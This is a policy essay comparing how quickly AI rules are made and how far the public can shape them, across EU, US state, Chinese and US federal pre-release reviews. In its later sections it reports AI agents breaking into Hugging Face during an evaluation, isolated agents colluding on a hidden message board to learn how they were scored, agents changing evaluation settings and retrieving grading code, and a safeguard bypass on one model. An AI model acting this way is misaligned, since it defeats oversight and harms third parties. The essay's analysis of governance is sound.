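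The experts published a first draft on 14 November 2024 and a second on 19 December, as the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) records. A third followed on 11 March 2025. They could change course with every draft, which was easier because the code is voluntary. A US agency would find this hard, because its final rule has to be a logical outgrowth of its proposal.

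The final version of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was due on 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July. The AI Office said it wanted to "prioritise extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders", according to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. STM represents academic publishers, who feared that the draft would weaken copyright protection. It reported that technology companies disliked the draft too. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* also described an intense lobbying campaign by the largest technology companies. Consultation and lobbying are hard to separate here because a company that asks for another round of feedback both takes part in the process and gains time.

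Despite the ten-week delay, the Act's duties for general-purpose models still applied from 2 August, so companies had about three weeks to study the final code instead of three months. The short notice probably did little harm, because the AI Office could not enforce the duties for another year, or two years for models already on the market. These dates come from *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

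The companies that make the models had the most chances to speak. They attended the general meetings and had their own workshops with the lead drafters, the fourth in late March 2025. According to the European Commission, with the third draft the drafters planned extra workshops for civil society groups and for businesses that build on the models.

That third draft also moved threats to fundamental rights off the main list of risks that companies must assess. The drafters argued that a model's maker can't know everything its customers will do with it, so the customers should answer for applications that violate people's rights. Human rights groups objected. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin said the final code tried to "split the difference", but fundamental rights stayed off the main list.

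Some members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of public transparency measures and accepted weaker risk provisions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Tech Policy Press also published an argument that the code had become substantially weaker. These critics wanted a stricter code, so their word alone is not enough, but anyone can check it against the published drafts. The late changes are more troubling than earlier ones because people who objected to the final text had no further draft to comment on, whereas those who objected to something in the second draft could try to reverse it in the third.

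Even the number of participants is uncertain. IDPC put it at over 1,000, and Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) at more than 1,400.

### Duties postponed for lack of standards

The AI Act also sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, such as some biometric tools and AI used as a safety component in a regulated product. These duties were to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

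Public consultation didn't cause this delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes it to the late arrival of technical standards, which turn the law's general requirements into steps a company can follow, and to the slow creation of national authorities to supervise the rules. It does not explain why the standards were late. If the committees writing them struggled to agree, negotiation among specialists was partly responsible, but that is very different from a public comment period.

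The Commission asked people about the problems before proposing the amendment. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Commission, 2025) reports 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025, 513 to a four-week call for evidence that autumn, and 106 from small and medium-sized companies. Fewer people commented on postponing the AI duties than these totals suggest, because the spring consultations concerned AI adoption, cybersecurity and data, with added questions about simplifying the rules, and the autumn call covered a larger package of digital laws.

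The Commission then skipped the usual impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no real options to compare. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, replied that the wider package made substantive changes without a proper study of their effects. The critics have a point, because a 16-month postponement leaves people without the planned protection for that time, and the Commission could at least have compared it with a shorter one.

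Legislators made important changes to the Commission's proposal. The Commission wanted the duties to start when standards or other support became available. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so a slow standards committee can't delay the duties by itself, although legislators could move the dates again. The Commission also proposed to stop requiring companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, but the final law still requires companies to take measures to support that understanding. The EU also removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through a separate legal act, which simplified the procedure with little loss of participation.

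The amendment moved quickly but nearly missed its deadline. Parliament agreed its position on 26 March 2026 and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. Until then, companies couldn't be certain whether to spend money on complying in August.

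### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, failed when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. The bill would have required companies to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have placed duties on suppliers of computing power as well as on developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

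Newsom commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025. The next month Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, proposed lighter rules by amending another bill, SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (UC Davis Graduate School of Management, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state.

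The rewritten bill, SB 53, took about six months to come into force, but 15 months passed between the veto of the first bill, SB 1047, and the day SB 53 took effect. Political disagreement caused the longer wait. The wait may have been useful, because the commissioned experts developed the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 follows, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. People who thought SB 1047 was already right will see 15 months without protection, followed by a weaker law.

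SB 53 passed quickly, but its first year has left questions about how to carry it out unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) sets out choices California faces, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their published plans should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Legislators can pass a statute quickly by leaving hard questions like these for later. Ziosi and colleagues still defend acting early because they expect the disclosures to give lawmakers evidence for better rules. They are not entirely detached observers, as one contributor has since joined the state's emergency services office and another has joined Anthropic.

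New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after securing amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. The six months between passage and signature ended in a bargain over what the law should require, and public consultation was not the reason for the delay. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed the similarity between the two states' laws because developers can largely follow one set of rules.

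In 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The main difference is that only Illinois requires developers to hire an independent evaluator. California's legislators added this requirement in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. New York's included it in the first version of RAISE but dropped it after fierce opposition.

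Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reports the same pattern across AI law more broadly, in which state lawmakers returned with narrower bills after governors vetoed or derailed ambitious ones. CSIS observes that the laws that passed tend to match what companies already do. That fits the capture argument, but it would also happen if legislators had learned from companies which duties were practical. In Illinois, at least, the industry lost on a point it had won elsewhere.

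Smaller companies may have had less say. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the startup advocacy group Engine, warns that the shared template may suit the largest developers but still burden the startups that build on their models. In all three states, people could lobby legislators or speak at hearings, but no legislator had to explain in writing why an objection was wrong.

### China's two attempts in a year

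China issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media, on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, argues that ChatGPT made the rules obsolete almost immediately. That is too harsh on at least one rule, the duty to label synthetic content, which makes sense for any system that produces it. But the rules weren't designed for a chatbot that millions of people would use at work and school.

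The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took public comments until 10 May. It adopted the interim measures later that month, and they came into force on 15 August. The draft had required that generated content be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. In the final text, the regulator instead asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public. Companies had good reason to ask for both changes, but it is unclear how much their comments contributed to either.

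China took comments for a month and still acted within four months of the draft. That speed was possible partly because its regulator had wide powers and could act without a new statute, so a US agency can't match it just by shortening its comment period.

### The White House changes course

In Washington, a change of government held back binding rules more than any procedure did. President Trump's administration spent 2025 opposing regulation it considered burdensome, and in December it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Its position shifted in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself.

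Officials briefly considered requiring companies to submit their most capable models for government review before release. The order they issued in June made this voluntary, according to CSIS. The government used an existing power much more abruptly on 12 June, when it issued an export control directive that blocked anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos or Fable. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 the same day. The directive makes it easy to understand LawAI's complaint about improvised action without due process. An agency that can't make a considered rule in time may still act, using whatever blunt power it already has.

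The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), calls it a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

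Three months from signature to the first deadline is fast compared with the other cases here. Because the commitments are voluntary, the government didn't have to take comments on them, and a company that breaks one would not be breaking a law. Companies are supposed to have auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may have to choose an auditor without knowing exactly what it will need to check. Outside experts could have pointed out this problem in a two-week comment period.

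### Who brings evidence to US agencies

US agencies have asked for comments on AI many times, but few binding rules have followed. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 40 proposals and requests for information on AI from ten agencies. They analysed 2,664 substantive comments, using a language model to find the sources each one cited. In a test on hand-labelled comments, the model found more than 80% of the citations.

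A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table compares other commenters with businesses, at equal length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universities | 2.4 times as many | 8.2 times | 1.2 times* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times | 2.8 times* |
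| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | 1.1 times* | 3.3 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |

*The difference was not statistically significant.

According to the study's abstract, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The detailed results support this for research, but for legal sources the difference was clear only for civil society groups and for trade associations, which the abstract leaves out.

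These results complicate Wagner's theory of information capture. If companies were overwhelming agencies with citations, their comments should contain many, but they contained fewer than those of every other group except individuals. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the capture argument.

Wagner's argument is about volume, which the comparison at equal length leaves out. In the researchers' model, a comment that is twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. A company that sends 6,000 words would therefore cite about as many sources as a university that sends 3,000, and officials would have twice as much to read. Businesses also sent more comments than any other group, 709 of the 2,664. A company can therefore cite few sources for the length of its comment and still take up a large share of an official's time.

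Counting citations also misses some of the most useful evidence. Suppose an AI company describes an unpublished test in which its model helped volunteers plan a cyberattack, and a university cites ten articles about cyberattacks in general. The university would score much higher, though the agency might learn more from the company. Businesses mostly cited websites, and the researchers could not tell how many of these were serious technical reports rather than marketing.

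Trade associations blur the division between business and everyone else. They often represent the same companies, but their comments cited far more law than the companies' own. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which a company describes its experience and its association makes the legal case. A company that relies on its association this way can submit a thin comment without weakening its case.

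The study's main limitation is that it measures what people gave the agencies, not what the agencies used. The researchers could not measure influence because many of the proposals and requests have not led to a regulation. They cite a survey of 115 former EPA officials who said they valued data and technical recommendations, which gives some reason to hope that well-supported comments count for more. But companies can also reach officials through private meetings and lobbying, and the study's data would not show whether an agency followed a company's advice from a meeting over a university's well-cited comment.

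More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work as evidence, and 38 of them made 55% of these citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so an agency that worries about one-sided evidence should also check comments from outside industry.

Comments did bring in recent research. About 42% of the citations to research articles were to preprints, which researchers release before other experts formally review them. If an AI agency waited for peer review, it would miss much of what its commenters know. To use preprints, it would need staff who could judge them.

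### Asking citizens and answering them

The researchers had to exclude most of the 13,698 comments they began with to make these comparisons. They dropped 10,452 that were under two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. Someone who writes one paragraph about losing work to an image generator may give an agency information it needs, even without citing any sources.

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) looked at how three governments treated comments on AI, including those from ordinary citizens, and found little sign that officials had changed their policies in response.

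| Country | Subject | Time to comment | Submissions | Government's next document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Safe and responsible AI | about 9 weeks, 2023 | 510 | Interim response after 5½ months |
| Colombia | National AI roadmap | 9 days, 2024 | 73 | Final roadmap after 6 days |
| United States | AI models that anyone can download | about 5 weeks, 2024 | 326 | Report after about 4 months |

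Colombia moved the fastest, with the least visible result. Its science ministry released a draft roadmap two days before opening the consultation, and one respondent complained that the document was hard to find. The ministry later said the comments had improved the roadmap, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and didn't identify any changes that came from the public.

The US government asked nine main questions with 52 parts, and most respondents answered only a few. About 74% of the submissions came from individuals. The final report acknowledged the request for comments but did not explain how the comments had affected its conclusions. Because this was a request for information and not a rulemaking, officials had no duty to respond to the comments.

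Australia did better. It held roundtables and an online town hall as well as taking written submissions, and its response matched public concerns to planned actions. For example, after commenters asked for specialist oversight, the government set up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still don't count Australia as responsive. That seems a little severe, though an advisory group is a small concession to people who wanted new rules.

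They also criticise all three governments because less than 1% of the population responded, which is an unrealistic standard. Australia would have needed more than 250,000 submissions, which would have taken much longer to sort and might not have revealed many new problems. Their complaint that the governments didn't answer the comments is stronger. A government can fix that without a longer comment period by publishing a short list of what people asked for, what it changed and what it refused. Without such a list, neither citizens nor researchers can tell whether anyone read the comments or whether they made a difference.

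## Safety checks timed to model releases

In 2024, the US government took about five months to collect comments on downloadable AI models and report on them. At the 2026 pace, a company would release two new top models in that time. Pre-release evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities or failures before its developer makes it widely available, has to be finished in days or weeks. In mid-2026, the US government went beyond testing and began pushing companies to restrict access to their strongest new models while it checked them. It did this with few written rules and no role for the public.

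### The government reviews of mid-2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced AI models, was already running such tests by agreement with the companies. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies also gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards, which help testers see what a model can do without safeguards.

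On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that built on these tests. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that the order gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework in which a developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other early users get it. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days of access. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. The order expressly creates no licence or permit requirement.

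Officials intervened twice before that framework existed. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, with roughly 90 minutes' notice according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic couldn't tell that quickly which users were foreign nationals, so it shut the model off for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

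Anthropic also reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company has an interest in that finding, but it had little chance to argue the point beforehand. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm calls the government's action the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review, which leaves a company few ways to appeal.

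Officials asked OpenAI, without a legal order, to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June the company opened a preview to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). By OpenAI's measure, the model had not reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that it had found the beginnings of attacks on two web browsers but had not produced a working attack. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

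OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If so, the review affected the product, but outsiders can't tell whether the changes made it safer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a White House official who denied that the government had approved anything, saying "no such permission is required or granted". Without formal permission there is no formal refusal either, so a company that disliked the government's request would have had no clear decision to challenge in court.

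Both reviews were quick, but officials were improvising. A source told Axios that the export controls might have been avoided if companies and the government had already agreed on how to judge the severity of a bypass (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*).

The White House finished its framework by the 1 August deadline and declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in Washington on 4 August to review it. The framework therefore had something like a comment period, mainly for the companies whose models it covers. Sources told Axios that it excludes open models, whose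 files anyone can download. In September, people familiar with it still couldn't tell Axios who would review the models or exactly which ones the framework covered.

### What happens when testing runs late

Several people have proposed writing these improvised reviews into law, and others would add checks at different points in a model's life. The proposals differ most in what the government could do about a dangerous model.

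| Mechanism | Timing | Could the government stop the model? | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House framework | Up to 30 days before early partners get access | No | Finished in August, voluntary |
| OpenAI's framework | Before release, with a legal deadline | No | Proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | Before release, and afterwards if needed | Yes | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, in an emergency | Bill introduced on 23 July |
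| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days before use in AI research | An agency could lengthen the wait | Proposal |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days before use in AI research | No | Voluntary trial, announced on 30 November |

OpenAI published its framework in June, and Khan (2026) goes through it line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the framework, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for testing before release. CAISI would assess each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it couldn't approve or block the release. The developer would then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

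That deadline could matter when companies release models close together. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart in September. Suppose both companies had submitted their models 30 days before release, and CAISI needed 25 days for each and could test only one at a time. It would have finished Fable 5.1 on day 25, leaving seven days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI's plan would have allowed the company to release GPT-6 Astra with less than a third of the testing done. A law requiring the full test before release would have delayed the model by 18 days.

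More staff would ease the problem under either rule. CAISI's budget was $15 million in July, and the Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI action plan. Khan suggests a missed deadline could trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She accepts that OpenAI's design has the advantage of stopping a single government office from acting as a censor, but she thinks the design is weakest for the worst risks, because publishing a warning doesn't undo a catastrophe.

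OpenAI's plan would show the public more than the 2026 reviews did, because people could read CAISI's findings and the company's response. It offers them less say over the tests. CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures, and Khan notes that the plan omits notice and comment even though the duties would be binding. She worries that constant updating without open consultation would lead to regulatory capture.

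Anthropic proposed a stronger check eight days later, modelled on aviation regulation. Under the proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* alongside the proposal. The essay compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello.

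In November Amodei extended the idea to frontier training and to models that a company uses only internally. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Amodei also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Any decision to block a model would follow a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports the power to block models but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature.

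A government with the power to block releases could mistakenly deprive companies and customers of a useful model, which is a good reason to require written reasons and a quick appeal. The company could at least name the decision it was contesting. If the government lacked that power, a mistaken release could harm people who never had a chance to object.

### The FRONTIER Act

A third approach is to respond to accidents. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, seven weeks after releasing a longer discussion draft. Developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the draft. Three of the four reporting triggers require no injury or damage: theft of a model's files, a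 model deceiving its developer to escape controls, and loss of control over a model.

These definitions matter as much as the reporting deadline. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of that delay by listing in the statute what triggers a report, though lawyers could argue for a long time about what counts as losing control. Until Commerce wrote further rules, a report would need only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

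The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The company would get an expedited hearing at which the government had to prove its case, and Anthropic had no similar hearing in June.

Outsiders would get less. Members of the public could submit incident reports through a confidential channel and look up the larger developers in a public register. But the bill drops the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so an engineer who used the channel could lose their job. It also doesn't let officials demand documents after they receive a report.

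Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that Trahan argues AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A confidential reporting desk with no new money and no investigators would only partly achieve that. The bill would also override state laws in California, New York and Illinois on the duties it covers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas.

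The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

Checks before public release miss a model that a company already uses in its own laboratory. This matters because AI companies use their models to develop better ones, and the process could speed up until people no longer understand or control it. To prevent this, Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a legal speed limit under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

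Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. It is also delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend).

If a company releases a model every ten weeks, a 14-day wait takes up a fifth of the cycle. A 60 to 90 day wait would keep the company's researchers roughly one release behind its best model, but they could continue their research with the previous model, which may be nearly as good. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

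Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He expects the 14-day wait to delay it by about two weeks if a company keeps to the wait throughout, and the six-week training delay to push it back by only two or three days. All these forecasts come from models built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent of one another. Lifland also stresses how uncertain his own forecasts are.

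Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed waits would not provide that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days almost absurdly short. If six more generations of models remain before the dangerous stage, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total 12 weeks.

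A wait could still be useful if somebody used it to look for problems. It delays only the company's research, so customers could use the model while outside experts read the risk assessment and responded. In Anthropic's trial, though, the company decides which models advance the frontier, and the public can't see when training ended or what researchers used the next day, so someone on site would have to check.

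### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as an employee. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

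OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), they can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A six-week delay would take more than half the usual time between models, so a public limit on delays would be useful.

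Embedded evaluators can see problems while there is still time to fix them, which a commenter outside the company usually can't. Unlike bank examiners, who work for the government and have a legal right to be there, these evaluators entered because the companies agreed. They can warn people about a model but can't stop its release. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to admit evaluators, and the White House accord encouraged similar steps.

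The public depends on these evaluators to choose the right questions and publish the answers, and has no right to demand an investigation or appeal a redaction. Evaluators could at least publish how much the company removed and why, so that readers know when a finding is missing.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to the courts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face reported the attack, and OpenAI published its own account five days later. Forlini reports that Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its models.

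METR's August investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Government action took longer to become public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began its inquiry that summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building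 AI without safeguards* (2026).

| When | Step | What outsiders could learn or do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | Victim's report, then OpenAI's five days later | Read each company's account |
| August | METR's report | Read an independent account of the agents' behaviour |
| Mid-October | FTC confirms subpoenas | Learn of the inquiry, but not read the documents |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit | Read the allegations, and follow the case in court |

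OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after METR's report but before California sued, and GPT-6.2 Astra the day after the lawsuit. A court may eventually compel evidence and impose penalties, but METR's report was the only independent account to come out before the next top model. METR presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation to trace so many agents, so the report's speed depended on the company's willingness to help.

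A check before public release might have come too late, because the agents did the damage during the company's own testing. Axios reported in September that the White House framework has no public standard for reporting incidents and that existing state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act probably would cover it, as a loss of control. If the bill's reporting period had started when Hugging Face disclosed the incident, OpenAI's report would have been due two days before the company published its own account. But that report would have gone to the Commerce Department, and the bill wouldn't have guaranteed the public a copy.

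This incident also had a victim who could report it publicly. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI that on 19 July five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. People outside the company might not have noticed those actions.

### What has to stay secret

Some of this work needs secrecy. If officials had published the method for bypassing Fable 5 before Anthropic blocked it, attackers could have copied it. A company that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them without making it safer. Companies may also refuse to hand over model versions with weak safeguards, or hold back evidence of failures, if they expect rivals to read what they submit. The White House argues that national security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal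 agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*.

That argument applies better to the tests than to the rules for using them. The June order classified the benchmarks and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework itself. When reporters asked for the framework, an official replied that the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone just because it was unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". TNW, a technology news site, argues that the hidden thresholds and the 30-day window together create a barrier that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge.

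Secrecy may also favour the largest companies. A small developer that learns the rules a month after its rivals has less time to prepare, and it can't show that officials treated it differently if it doesn't know how they treated anyone else. On 7 August, the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participants under freedom of information law. It sued four agencies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records "is measured in weeks", and the group wanted them by 30 September, when Congress faced a deadline on related cybersecurity protections.

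The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing model evaluations until they had put the new order into effect. If that is right, the government told the public less about the models it tested as those models became more powerful.

The government could keep test questions and unfixed vulnerabilities secret and still publish who reviews a model, how long they have, what they can ask for and how a company can appeal. It could publish a finding once the danger has passed. Anthropic described the Fable 5 bypass in general terms on 30 June, 18 days after the export controls, when its new filter was ready. Anthropic has also proposed four public criteria for judging a bypass: how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it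 and how easily they could find it. Outside researchers could criticise those criteria without seeing a working attack.

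## Faster ways to hear the public, and how they have been tested

Long before a particular model exists, an agency could consult the public once on general rules, such as which abilities count as dangerous and what evidence would show that a model has them. It could then apply those rules to each new model within weeks. In US law, a decision about one company's product is usually an order, not a rule, so it doesn't need its own round of notice and comment.

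### Consulting once, deciding many times

Environmental agencies do something similar when they follow a broad programmatic review with shorter, tiered ones. Zapatka and Landau compared how long each kind of review took for low-carbon energy and power-line projects.

| Type of review | Median days from start to decision |
| --- | --- |
| Standard EIS | 1,087 |
| Programmatic EIS | 914 |
| Tiered EIS | 593 |
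| Tiered EA | 734 |
| Standard EA | 421 |

A tiered EIS took 494 fewer days than a standard one, not counting the broad review that the agency has to finish first. If an agency began a typical broad review on the day the first developer applied, that developer would wait about 1,507 days instead of 1,087. Developers who applied after the broad review was complete would each save 494 days. Counting every day of review equally, the agency would begin to save time overall with the second project, when the total would be 2,100 days instead of 2,174.

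Tiered EAs took 313 days longer than standard ones, which is harder to explain. Zapatka and Landau think tiering saves time when it lets an agency write an EA for a project that would otherwise need a full EIS. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the data which projects those were. The samples are also small, since only 161 of the 1,326 EAs and EISs were programmatic or tiered. Agencies may also choose tiering for places they already know well, where any review would be quick.

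Tiering should suit AI better than energy in one respect, because new top models arrive about once a month and one broad consultation could serve dozens of decisions. But the consultation would also go out of date faster. A company or campaign group could argue that a new model was too different from anything the public had considered, as with the data centre that officials approved using a solar plant's review. The general rule could reduce this risk by describing abilities instead of products and stating in advance what would make a model too unusual for the fast procedure.

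### Sorting comments with language models

An agency could also keep the comment period but spend less time reading the comments. At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse them, according to Spangher and colleagues.

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 1,260 comments on a proposal about what food shops that accept food stamps must stock. The models matched a human reader's judgment of whether the writer supported the proposal on 93% to 96% of a test set of 150 comments. They were much less consistent about the writer's main argument. When the models could name the argument freely, all four agreed on only 1.4% of comments. When they had to choose from 17 categories that experts had drawn up, all four agreed on 29.9%, and their accuracy ranged from 41% to 70%.

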